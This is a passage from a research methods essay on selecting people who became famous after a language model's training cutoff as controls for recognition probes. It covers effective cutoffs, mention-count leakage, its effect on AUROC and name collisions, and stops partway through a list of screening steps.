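Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. First, new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. Most developers use CommonCrawl, a public archive that releases a new batch of web pages every few months, and a batch from 2023 includes copies of Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2016. In RedPajama's data, over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Second, developers try to remove duplicates but miss many, including copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The Falcon developers excluded Wikipedia's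 own site from their web dataset, but a model trained only on that dataset still had an effective cutoff of around January 2020, because other sites had copied the articles.

These earlier dates are unsuitable for selecting post-cutoff people. Someone who became famous in 2021 would probably have an article in RedPajama's 2023 copy of Wikipedia, even though the effective cutoff is 2019. The measurement shows which version of a long-standing article the model predicts best, and an article about a newly famous person has no old versions to outnumber the recent one. News stories are a better comparison because newspapers rarely rewrite them. When Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on *New York Times* articles, perplexity rose for articles from early 2020 in the models whose web data ended then, so in that case the effective cutoff matched the stated one.

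### Newer measurements and later training stages

More recent studies ask the model questions. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death, and an algorithm that finds the dates at which a model's average score drops. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 both have a declared cutoff of December 2023, but the smaller model's score dropped in March 2023, while the larger model's dropped twice, in February and September 2023. The two models probably had the same training text, in which case the larger one retained more information from that text about the middle of 2023. A low score is therefore weak evidence that text about an event was absent from the training data.

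Testing a model's knowledge period by period may not reveal a cutoff date if the model is very small or weak. Pęzik and colleagues found no drop in accuracy for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B because it answered almost nothing correctly in any period. Asking a model for its own cutoff is even less reliable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, almost three years before the date OpenAI declares.

An effective cutoff can also be later than the official one. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about financial news for each month. They fitted a curve to the results, with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau, and reported the first month of the low plateau as the effective cutoff. For GPT-5.6 Sol this was June 2026, although the official cutoff is February 16. When the researchers resampled the questions, the result ranged from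 March to June, so the size of the gap is uncertain. June was also the latest month the method could give, because the test period ended in July, when the model came out, and the low plateau had to last at least two months. For three other models with official dates (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5), the measured month matched the official one.

Recent text can also enter a model during later stages of training. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then on smaller sets of instructions, example answers and human preferences. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cautions that a stated cutoff may cover only the first stage, so preference data collected later can reveal a little about events after that date. *MADE* (2026), a benchmark of reports about faulty medical devices, notes that the Llama 3.1 to 3.3 models have a cutoff of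 December 2023, but a derivative, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B-v1.5, used training data released in July 2025. Those data may contain little about current events, but a researcher who used the original Llama cutoff for the derivative would overlook more than a year and a half of possible exposure.

Even the stated cutoff dates need checking. Anthropic gives two for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the full training data. Only the later date matters for whether the model could have read about someone. For gpt-oss-120b, *MADE* lists a cutoff of June 2024 and *LLMLagBench* lists July. DeepSeek-V3.2 has no public cutoff, according to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of whether models can judge what they know about financial history.

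Pęzik and colleagues and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* both recommend using the release date as an upper limit on the training cutoff. This works especially well for probe studies, which need open-weight models that anyone can download. Nobody can add training text to a file already on the researcher's computer. The limit applies only to that exact file, so a fine-tuned version needs its own date.

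### A rule for including people

The rule has two conditions. Include a person only if

*F* − *C* > *m*  and  *A* < *τ*

Here *F* is the date the person's fame began, and *C* is the latest plausible cutoff, the last date from which text could have entered any stage of training. *A* is the attention the person received before *C*, measured, for instance, by page views or news stories. The researcher chooses the margin *m* and the threshold *τ* before seeing any model results.

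For most open-weight models, *C* should be the release date. This choice is cautious because preparing a model for release takes months, but it excludes only people who became famous during those months. If the full training data are public, as with Pythia, the researcher can use the date of the newest text instead.

The date is already an upper limit, but adding a margin allows for errors in *F*. Fame usually builds up over some months, and the markers can lag behind it. Song titles have the same problem, since artists announce songs before releasing them. Ferrando and colleagues' check used songs from after August 2024, so the margin for Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, was as short as about a month. Six months seems reasonable for most people, but a year would be safer for athletes and musicians, whose early careers attract specialist coverage.

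The second condition is necessary because someone can become famous long after the cutoff and still have been mentioned often before it. The right value of *τ* depends on how few mentions can make a name familiar to a model. *τ* should be the same for everyone on the list, or researchers will be tempted to make exceptions for convenient names.

### Three people and one model

Llama 3.1 8B is a good example because researchers often use it in this kind of work and its dates are public. Its declared cutoff is December 2023, and Meta released it in July 2024, so *C* is July 2024. The margin in this example is six months. A full study would base the threshold on counts of page views or news stories, but a simple version can use only public records and require that the person had not held elected office or won a major prize before *C*.

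| Person | Onset of fame | Months after *C* | Record before *C* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diana Moreno | February 2026 | 19 | No elected office or major prize | Include |
| Zohran Mamdani | June 2025 | 11 | State Assembly member from January 2021 | Borderline |
| Donna Strickland | October 2018 | −69 | Nobel Prize in Physics | Exclude |

Strickland fails both conditions. No sensible margin or threshold would admit her, since Meta's training text covers the five years after her prize.

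Moreno won the special election for Mamdani's old Assembly seat in February 2026 and took office the next day. Her candidacy drew some attention in late 2025, but even November 2025 would be 16 months after the model's release, so she meets the date requirement. However, she is a local politician and much less famous than a mayor of New York. The rule sets no minimum for fame after the cutoff, so a researcher who wants the two groups to be equally prominent has to add one. Moreno would be a fair match for a state legislator from the known group, but not for a senator. Her name is also ordinary enough that other people are bound to share it, which requires a separate check.

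Mamdani easily meets the first condition. Even if a researcher dated his fame to March 2025, when he was still campaigning, it would come eight months after the model's release. The difficulty is his earlier record. In 2020, he beat a sitting Assembly member in a primary by 8,410 votes to 7,986, and local newspapers usually cover such upsets. He then served for three and a half years before the model came out. Fortune (2025) also describes his earlier sideline as a rapper, with songs from 2017 and 2019. Some coverage of his music may have used only his stage names, Young Cardamom and later Mr. Cardamom, but reports about him as a legislator would have used his real name.

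The simple threshold excludes Mamdani. One that allowed state politicians and excluded only those with national coverage would probably include him. Either threshold is acceptable, but the researcher has to choose before running the probe. In a large study, it is best to leave people like him out of the main list, then add them back and report whether the result changes. If the probe gives them higher scores than the people who clearly pass, their earlier record may be the reason.

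### How a list expires

A list of new entities has to change with the model. *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to *Entity Cloze By Date*, used only entities dated from January 2020 to September 2021 so that its three models would not have seen them. This range was safe for T5, a model from 2019. It was less certain for GPT-Neo, because that model's training data include the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, which could have contained a few entities from the first weeks of that year. The whole list is out of date for any model from 2023 or later.

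Under the inclusion rule, each person can be used only with models released before a certain date. Rearranging the first condition gives *C* < *F* − *m*, so with a six-month margin Mamdani is eligible only for models released before December 2024, and Moreno only for those released before August 2025. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model released in August 2026, is too late for both. Li and colleagues found that its accuracy on financial news did not reach the low plateau until March 2026, the month after Moreno took office, so its training data may cover her even though *BioStudyBench* lists its cutoff as September 2025.

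Telling a newer model to ignore recent events won't make an expired list usable again. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that telling models without reasoning to assume an earlier cutoff suppressed causally related knowledge in only about 19% of cases. *BioStudyBench* uses new papers for this reason. Such an instruction is even less useful with a probe, since a model could recognise a name internally while following an instruction not to discuss the person.

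Because eligibility depends on the model, a published list should store dates instead of a permanent label of "unknown". For each person, it needs:

- the exact name used in the experiment and a Wikidata identifier, so that nobody confuses two people with the same name;
- the date from each marker of fame, with its source and the day the researcher looked it up;
- monthly page views or news counts, so that other researchers can apply a different threshold.

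A separate file should hold the identifier of each model's exact weights, its declared cutoff, its release date and the value of *C*, so that a short program can determine which people are eligible for each model. Tang and colleagues made the three dates in *EvoWiki* adjustable for the same purpose. When researchers add people or correct a date, they should publish a new numbered version and keep the old one available, so that others can repeat an earlier experiment on the same names. *FinCutBench* prepares each month's questions in the second half of the following month. People need a longer delay, because researchers cannot tell whether attention is sustained until several months have passed. Expired names are worth keeping, because a later model that has learned about those people provides a useful comparison.

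Post-cutoff people are much easier to use with models that are at least two years old, because newer models have a limited supply of eligible names. With a six-month margin, only people who become famous after February 2027 will be eligible for Qwen3.8-27B. Finding the 250 or so names needed for a precise comparison could take another year or more, especially if they have to match the known group in occupation and age. For Llama 3.1 8B, researchers can already choose from everyone who has become famous since early 2025.

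## Mentions before fame and how they contaminate the control group

*Leakage* occurs when the training data contains text about a person the researcher counts as unknown. The inclusion rule limits leakage by excluding people who received more than a set amount of attention before the cutoff. Where to set that threshold depends on how much a model can learn from a few mentions.

### Where the early text comes from

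Athletes probably leave the most text before they become famous. A footballer who becomes a star at 22 has usually been on published team lists since her mid-teens, and these often give her age, position and home town. Local newspapers cover school matches, talent contests and council elections. Scientists have staff pages and papers. An actor's name may appear in the credits of single television episodes for years. People often use a username on social media, so their posts can add text about them without including the name that the researcher will test.

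Mentions in coverage of a famous relative are easier to overlook. Zohran Mamdani's mother is the film director Mira Nair, so a profile of her could have mentioned him years before he ran for office.

One wire story can run on dozens of newspaper sites, and developers fail to remove many of the duplicates from training data. A model may therefore train many times on the same two sentences about a teenager who later became famous.

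### Names, people and facts

A name can appear often in the training text even when none of that text is about the person on the list. Some of it will be about other people with the same name, and some will contain nothing to learn, such as a photo credit.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, rather than all documents that mention the subject's name. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these documents with *entity linking*, software that identifies which person or thing each name refers to. In a sample they read, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

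The joint counts predicted which questions a model would get right. Counts of the subject alone did too, except on questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Most facts about a future celebrity are probably that rare, so the number of times her name occurs is a poor guide to whether the model can answer questions about her. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) also found that joint mentions predicted correct answers better than mentions of the subject alone or Wikipedia page views did.

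However, a probe tests recognition, which may need less text than a correct answer does. For example, the probe on Brzezinka's smallest model recognised famous athletes about whom the model could not answer questions consistently. Counting only documents that contain a fact could therefore miss people whose names the model already recognises. It is safer to also count documents that mention the name.

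### Searching an open corpus

A few developers, including those of Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, publish their training text, which researchers can index and search. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used infini-gram to index the 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's training text. This took seven days on 16 machines and about 100 terabytes of storage. The index counts exact strings and combinations of them, so a researcher can count all mentions of a name and then only those that appear with a club or home town.

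String searches miss passages that refer to someone as "the young goalkeeper", and they return passages about other things with the same name. Gottesman and colleagues compared several methods on English Wikipedia, using a language model to judge whether each passage was about the right entity. As they retrieved more passages per entity, the share of correct ones fell to 84% for a search for the exact name and to 27% for a search that ignored capitalization and included nicknames, but stayed above 97% for entity linking.

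Adding nicknames therefore did more harm than good. Mozafari and colleagues kept only the nicknames that another model judged unambiguous. For a list of a few hundred people, it is probably enough to search for the full name and read a couple of dozen of the passages the search returns.

Srinivas and colleagues used infini-gram to count real and invented names in the Pile. For each relation (a type of fact, such as where someone was born), they sampled 1,000 names, half of them real. The median count for real names ranged from 112 to 1,989 by relation, while the typical invented name was almost absent. Invented names were most common for the relation that links people to places, and the probe was also least accurate there. The researchers suggest that this contamination made the probe less accurate, and acknowledge that it may have skewed their results. There were too many names for them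 to check every one.

Their explanation is possible, but one or two mentions give a model very little to learn from. The quality of the invented names may matter more. The researchers asked a language model for names that suited the original person's background, such as Australian-sounding names to replace the cyclist Allan Peiper. A believable full name is more likely to belong to a real person, and it also gives a probe fewer odd spellings to use. Both effects would appear in the same relation, but rerunning the probe without the invented names that occur in the Pile would help separate them. If the score stayed low, contamination would not be the main cause.

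Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, searched for real people instead. They wanted to know whether models could fill gaps in the life stories of people missing from the historical record, so they needed people who barely appeared in the training text of the model OLMo-2. They started with up to 10,000 names from a collection of Black writing and kept those that occurred in at least three documents and at most 50 times in the collection. Then they counted each name in all of the training text, using the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which finds every name in a single pass.

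A name with 100 or more matches counted as seen. This left 322 names, which the researchers cut to 156 by hand, removing duplicates and people whom the documents mention only in passing. The algorithm also matches parts of words (it finds "Ann" in "Annex"), so they checked a sample of the passages that produced low counts.

The threshold of 100 matches is stricter than it looks, because the count includes namesakes and fragments of words. Someone with 90 matches may have only a few real mentions. But the threshold would also admit someone with 90 articles about her, which is too many for a control group in a probe study.

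### How many mentions are enough

Accuracy rises gradually with the number of relevant training documents, so no number of mentions separates people the model knows from people it doesn't. For BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on trivia questions rose from 25% with about 10 relevant documents to over 55% with about 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, deleted the documents relevant to a sample of questions, and trained it again. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had done badly on them too.

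Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, fitted a curve to this kind of result. They trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both halves of each fact. The probability of a correct answer after *x* such sentences was

*F*(*x*) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + *x*)^α

where α measures how quickly a model learns. Their best model, with 360 million parameters, had an α of 0.12. The formula then gives 12% for a fact with no sentences, 34% for 10, 49% for 100 and 62% for 1,000. The test was multiple choice, so the 12% includes lucky guesses. The curve is also too low at the top, since this model answered 85% of the questions correctly when the fact had at least 1,024 sentences. Still, most of the rise happens well before 1,000, and there is no jump at 100.

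Larger models generally need fewer mentions. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics, and looked up how often other papers had cited the ones that the models got right. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. For 16 of the models, they fitted

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* + *c*)

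where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of papers on the topic and *c* is a constant. Dividing 1.48 by 0.46 gives 3.2, so making a model ten times larger helps about as much as multiplying the papers on a topic by 10^3.2, or roughly 1,600. That ratio can't be applied to mentions of a person, because *S* describes a whole topic, and the formula explains only 60% of the variation. But it is a good reason not to reuse a threshold from a small model on a large one.

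The evidence on model size is less consistent for very rare facts. Gottesman and colleagues tested models with at most a billion parameters and found that size helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but had little effect on rarer ones. Christoph and colleagues' larger models did better on rare facts too. Differences between the tests may explain some of the disagreement, because picking an answer from a list takes less knowledge than producing it. A probe may detect even fainter knowledge than a multiple-choice test.

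Other studies suggest that people with a small academic record are fairly safe to use as unknown names. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models for a computer scientist's subfield and one genuine detail, such as a paper or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not do this reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. Among researchers with similar citation counts, models recognised some and not others. At the other extreme, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model reproduced references to papers with more than 1,248 citations almost word for word.

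Exact repetition, as in wire stories and copied profiles, is a different case. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that models began to reproduce book passages after about 64 exposures at 1 billion parameters, 32 at 3 billion and 16 at 8 billion. The paper suggests that 2 or 3 exposures might be enough at 70 billion, but that is an extrapolation from three models.

The effect of a given number of mentions also depends on the size of the training corpus. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted made-up biographies into training text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models memorised the biographies less well in the larger corpus. If this holds at larger scales, the number of mentions should be divided by the size of the corpus. OLMo-2 trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so Sui and colleagues'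 100 matches would correspond to about 2.5 in a corpus of 100 billion.

All these studies measured recall, and none establishes how many mentions make a name familiar to a probe. An experiment on the Hubble models could measure this directly. Wei and colleagues chose at random which biographies to repeat, so names inserted 16 times differ systematically from names never inserted only in their exposure. Until someone runs that experiment, a cautious rule for models of around 8 billion parameters would be to accept people with fewer than 10 confirmed mentions, exclude those with more than 100, and analyse the rest separately. These thresholds are a judgement, and larger models need lower ones.

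### What leakage does to the AUROC

Suppose that a share *L* of the control group is in fact known to the model, and that these people score just like the known group. Let *A* be the AUROC for known people against people who really are unknown. Pick one known person and one person from the control group at random. With probability 1 − *L*, the second person is unknown, and the known one scores higher with probability *A*. With probability *L*, both are known, and the chance is 0.5. So

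observed AUROC = (1 − *L*)*A* + 0.5*L*

If *A* is 0.98 and *L* is 0.2, the observed value is 0.784 + 0.1 = 0.884. A reader would interpret this as a much weaker recognition signal, although the probe works as well as before.

Assuming that leaked people score like famous ones is usually too pessimistic, because someone with a few lines in a local newspaper is likely to score somewhere between the two groups. In that case, *B*, the AUROC for known people against faintly known ones, replaces 0.5. By the earlier conversion from AUROCs to distances, an *A* of 0.98 puts the group averages 2.9 standard deviations apart. If the leaked people are halfway between, *B* is 0.85, and if they are a quarter of the way up from the unknown group, it is 0.94.

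| Share leaked (*L*) | Leaked people score like known ones | Halfway | A quarter of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| 0.10 | 0.932 | 0.967 | 0.976 |
| 0.20 | 0.884 | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| 0.40 | 0.788 | 0.927 | 0.963 |

Faint leakage is therefore a minor problem for this comparison, even when it affects many people. A few people with extensive coverage before the cutoff distort it more. If one post-cutoff person in ten were fully known, leakage alone could explain the drop from 0.98 against invented names to 0.93 against post-cutoff names in the hypothetical results for four groups.

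Leakage has the opposite effect when the researcher compares post-cutoff people with invented names. If a fifth of the post-cutoff group is fully known, a probe that detects only knowledge would score 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.596 instead of 0.5, and the researcher might conclude that the probe responds to the spelling of real names. With 42 names in each group, 0.596 is within the range expected by chance, so a study of that size would probably not reveal the leakage.

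The formulas apply to a fixed probe that scores new names. If the probe is also trained on leaked people labeled "unknown", the wrong labels can distort its weights and may lower the score further.

### Dropping, matching and grading

The simplest remedy is to drop everyone whose mention count is above a chosen threshold. This is easy to explain and repeat, but it changes the makeup of the list. It removes more athletes and politicians, whose careers leave a record, than people who became famous overnight. It also removes people with common names, whose counts include mentions of others with the same name. Researchers then have to match the known group on occupation again. Since a precise comparison takes about 250 names, a very strict threshold may also leave too few.

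Dropping the control names with the highest probe scores raises the AUROC whether or not the model has read about those people, so it is not an acceptable way to remove contaminated names. A high score is a good reason to look up someone's early coverage, but the decision to exclude them should depend on that coverage.

Matching people by their number of mentions before the cutoff works only for some comparisons. A researcher can pair a singer who became famous after the cutoff and has 30 earlier mentions with an obscure singer who also has 30. Leakage then affects both groups about equally, so any remaining difference must come from something else, such as stage names. Matching people who were already famous with unknown people this way makes no sense, since famous people are known largely because there is so much text about them.

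The third option is to keep everyone and treat familiarity as a matter of degree. The researcher plots each person's probe score against log(1 + count) and looks at where the scores start to rise. A steady rise would be better evidence that the probe responds to exposure than a single comparison of two groups. Christoph and colleagues also argue for a graded measure, because a model can answer a question correctly at one point in training and wrongly later.

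Raw name counts may be too noisy for this, though. Tighidet and colleagues measured how much accuracy a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model lost when they replaced the names in each of 100 documents with fictitious ones. The correlation between this loss and the average count of the original names was −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03. Averaging over a whole document could easily hide a real effect, but the result is a reason not to expect accuracy loss to track name counts closely.

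It is probably best to use a strict threshold, set in advance, for the main result, and then plot everyone's scores, including those of the people the threshold excluded. If people with 10 to 100 mentions score no higher than people with none, the threshold was stricter than necessary.

### When the training text is closed

Most developers do not publish their training text. The easiest solution is to run the experiment on a model whose training text is public, as Sui and colleagues did. For other models, an open corpus can stand in for the closed one. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same trivia questions in five corpora, and the rank correlations between the corpora's counts were 0.87 to 0.97. Trivia questions mostly concern well-documented facts, so the agreement is probably weaker for little-known people.

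For Llama 3.1 8B, the training text of OLMo 3 is a convenient substitute for the model's own. It runs to the end of 2024, after the model's release but before anyone eligible under the six-month margin became famous. Llama 3 models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as OLMo 3, so a researcher can double the number of mentions found as a first estimate.

A count of zero does not prove that a name is absent. If mentions were independent, zero would be compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected count of up to 3 in a corpus of that size, and so about 6 in Llama's, which is about twice as large. The real uncertainty is larger because newspapers copy each other, so mentions tend to come in clusters.

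Page views are a weaker substitute. In Mozafari and colleagues' data, the correlation between page views and mentions in the training text was 0.82 for 400 people. But the sample combined the 200 people with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest, which makes a high correlation more likely. Among the 200 least-mentioned people, the correlation was 0.003. Page views can distinguish famous people from obscure ones, but they can't rank nearly unknown people by attention before the cutoff, as the inclusion rule requires. Where a searchable corpus is available, counts of confirmed mentions should replace page views.

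Wikidata is no better for this purpose. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 between how often entities occur in Wikidata and how often they occur in Dolma, an open training corpus.

Another method, *membership inference*, uses a model's output to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. Sui and colleagues did not rely on it because later studies found that such tests often did no better than guessing. In their own check, they compared OLMo-2's continuations of documents with the real text. The average similarity was 0.301 for documents their search had marked as seen and 0.278 for the others, a difference too small to classify any single document. For a closed model, the remaining option is to question it about each person.

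## When a new public figure shares a name with an older one

Diana Moreno passes the date test for Llama 3.1 8B, but other women have the same name, and the model's training text may cover some of them. A *name collision* occurs when a person counted as unknown shares all or part of a name with someone covered in the model's training text. The model may then respond to the newcomer's name as it would to a known one, even if its training text never mentioned her. This affects the AUROC the same way leakage does, because some names in the unknown group score too high. But a search for the newcomer's early press coverage won't reveal the cause, because the relevant training text is about someone else.

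### Kinds of collision

An identical full name is the worst case. If a young footballer named Michael Jackson became famous next year, "Who is Michael Jackson?" would consist of the same tokens whether the researcher meant him or the singer, so it would produce the same activations and the same probe score. Even a perfect probe would classify the footballer as known.

Sharing only a surname is more common and probably causes fewer problems. Sometimes the older person is a relative. Zohran Mamdani's father, Mahmood Mamdani, is a well-known Ugandan political scientist, and the surname is rare enough that much of what a model learned about it before 2025 probably concerned him. A model could therefore use the surname to guess correctly that Zohran Mamdani was born in Uganda, without knowing anything about him. A famous person who isn't a relative can have a similar effect if most uses of the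 surname refer to them. The same is true of given names like Hillary or Barack.

Popes and monarchs reuse names on purpose, with only a numeral to tell them apart. Performers often go by a first name or an ordinary word, which already refers to other people or things.

Writing names in a different script can also make them collide. Chinese names that differ in characters can become identical in the Latin alphabet, so "Wei Zhang" could be any of many people. Russian names have the opposite problem. They have several Latin spellings, so a search for one spelling can miss an older namesake whose name newspapers spelled differently. Some names also closely resemble the names of things that aren't people. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) collects real human names that are one letter away from the name of a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a bacterium or a mineral.

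### How part of a name can trigger recognition

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced how one language model recalls an athlete's sport from their name. They used names with a one-token first name and a one-token surname. In the first two layers, attention heads copy information about the first name to the surname's position, where the model adds it to the information about the surname. The next five MLP layers turn this sum into a sport (American football, baseball or basketball). A simplified model made of those five layers gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

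A sum treats the two parts of a name independently, which is a problem. Suppose a detector scores a name by adding a number for the first name to a number for the surname. Then

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

because both sides contain the same four numbers. If the detector puts both basketball players above some threshold, at least one of the recombined names must be above it too. To avoid this, the model needs a step that responds to the combination.

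The team found such steps, but the steps only partly removed the additive structure. The outputs of most of the five layers were 60 to 70% of the way to losing it. The residual stream, which keeps the original sum as well as the layers' outputs, was about 30% of the way there after the first of the five layers and 50% after the last.

A probe's raw score, *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, is linear in the activations, so if part of *h* is the sum of a first-name part and a surname part, part of the score is too. A newcomer with the surname Jordan then gets whatever the probe adds to the score for that surname. The full name still made a difference, since the early MLP layers gave larger outputs for real athletes' names than for recombinations of their first names and surnames. The study covered one model and three sports, and the team considered its larger attempt to explain the lookup mostly a failure,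 so the percentages may not carry over to other models.

The team also used a measure that researchers could apply to a probe. It compares a famous name with names that share only one of its parts:

excess = *s*(Michael Jordan) − *s*(Michael Smith) − *s*(Keith Jordan) + *s*(Keith Smith)

Suppose the four scores, in that order, are 4, 0, 1 and −2. The gap between Michael Jordan and Keith Smith is 6. The first name accounts for 2 of this, the surname for 3, and the combination of the two (the excess) for only 1. This probe would place every new Jordan about halfway between unknown and known. If the last three scores were all −2, the excess would be 6, and the shared surname would not raise a new Jordan's score. A real test would need many famous names, and control names with fewer bearers than Michael Smith.

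Such errors are easy to find in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. A filter built from one attention head and one neuron in that layer picks out real names such as Billy Graham and Elizabeth Warren, but it also accepts Anton Graham. If a surname belongs to a famous person, about five first names tend to pass with it, probably because they also occur in other well-known names. Later layers may correct many of these errors.

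In their 2026 search for neurons tied to single entities, Yona and colleagues also found some overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same neuron ranked first for Troy and Helen of Troy, for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and for Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded the neurons at the last token. This suggests that a shared surname is riskier than a shared first name, at least where the surname comes last. But Mexico and New Mexico had different neurons, so a shared last word doesn't always lead to a shared neuron.

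If a newcomer's name activated an older person's neuron, the model might retrieve facts about the older person. Yona and colleagues replaced names in questions with the letter X and, at the X, activated the neuron for the missing person or place. In 63.3% of the questions that the model could answer with the name present, its top five predictions then included the start of a correct answer. When they activated a different entity's neuron instead, the figure was 1.8%. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, so the 63.3% somewhat overstates how well the method works.

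If a newcomer's name is one letter away from a famous one, some models may confuse the two people and others may not. Qwen2.5-7B mostly treated misspellings of Obama's name as Obama, but the smaller Gemma 2 model treated "Michael Joordan" as unknown. Researchers need to check this on the model they use.

### What models write about people who share a name

In older studies, a first name alone could strongly suggest one person to a language model. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave models the start of a sentence ending in a first name and recorded the most likely next word. After "A new report from CNN says that Donald", the largest GPT-2 model gave "Trump" a probability of 99%. When the sentence introduced Donald as the speaker's best friend, "Trump" still got 34%. The type of sentence could also change which person came up. "Marco" led to "Rubio" (98%) in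 the news sentence, but to "Polo" (68%) after "A newly published biography of".

These results measure what a first name suggests before the model processes the surname. A different surname should remove much of that association, so the results are weak evidence about full names.

Models can also merge people whose full names are identical. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles that share a name. Each name belonged to 4.6 people on average. They gave five models passages from Wikipedia and asked for a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the death year of an American football figure.

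To measure this, Chiang and Lee had people check every claim in two ways. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 94.8% of the claims were true of somebody with the right name, but only 78.4% were true of the one person the biography seemed to describe. For ChatGPT, the figures were 98.3% and 92.1%. The models were given the passages, so the errors came from mixing up documents. These figures don't show whether models merge people to the same extent when they write from memory.

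Under some conditions, recent models still apply facts about a celebrity to an ordinary person with the same name. *When the Text Is Silent* gave three commercial models short texts about ordinary people with celebrities' names. One text says only that the person has joined a community choir and practises every evening. The models had to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender from the text alone, or answer that they couldn't tell. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the text used the celebrity's name than when it used an unrelated, synthetic name, and the celebrity's age bracket 14.9 points more often. It did this only with celebrities it recognised, and 98.6% of the unsupported labels were true of the celebrity.

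When the text contradicted the models' information about the celebrity, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, none of the three gave the celebrity's details. So even GPT-5.6 Luna seems to disregard the famous namesake when the text rules him out, but a bare question like "Who is X?" doesn't rule anyone out.

A model can also write a confident biography when there is no collision. Li and Shi found that models wrote entirely fabricated biographies of little-known researchers with common names, and some of the models never declined to answer. If a model describes Diana Moreno as a Colombian painter, the researcher has to check whether that painter exists. The name is contaminated if she does; otherwise the model probably made her up, as it might for any name.

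### Robert Prevost and Pope Leo XIV

Robert Prevost, an American from Chicago, became Pope Leo XIV on May 8, 2025, ten months after the release of Llama 3.1 8B, so he meets the six-month margin for that model. The names "Robert Prevost" and "Leo XIV" have very different histories in older text.

The main problem with "Robert Prevost" is leakage. He led the Augustinian order from 2001 to 2013, was a bishop in Peru from 2015, and in 2023 became a cardinal and head of the Vatican department that advises on choosing bishops. Catholic newspapers and Vatican websites covered these roles. A threshold based on public office and major prizes could easily miss this coverage, but a count of news stories would catch it. The count should include "Robert Francis Prevost", "Robert F. Prevost" and "Cardinal Prevost", because church documents often don't use the short form.

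The surname also carries a milder risk of collision. Its best-known older bearer is probably the Abbé Prévost, the eighteenth-century author of *Manon Lescaut*. English texts sometimes drop the accent from his name, and a tokenizer may split the two spellings differently.

"Pope Leo XIV" has almost the opposite history. No pope had used the name before May 2025, so a search of earlier text should find little besides fiction and speculation. It would look like an excellent unknown name by mention count alone, but its parts were already in use. Thirteen earlier popes were called Leo, and Louis XIV of France and Pope Benedict XIV share the numeral. This matters for a probe that reads the last token of the name, because that token is all or part of the numeral. A model can also infer from the title that he is a Catholic man who lives in Rome.

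Pope Leo XV and Pope Leo XVI can serve as controls because nobody has yet held either name. Llama 3.1 8B should have no more information about Leo XIV than about these two, so a probe that detects knowledge of the person should give all three names similar scores, well below the score for Leo XIII. If all four names score high, the probe is responding to "Pope Leo". Differences in how the tokenizer splits the numerals could complicate the comparison, but they are easy to check for.

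The model's answer is also informative. If the model describes Leo XIII, who died in 1903, it has confused the two popes. If it answers that there has been no Leo XIV, it is using information about the papacy from its training, and that answer was correct when the model was released.

For Llama 3.1 8B, I would leave Prevost out of the main list under either name.

### Screening the names

For everyone else on the list, a researcher can screen for collisions in five steps:

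1. **Write down every form of the name**: with and without accents and middle names, in the original script and its usual Latin spellings, and any birth, married or stage name. Choose one form for the prompt and keep to it.
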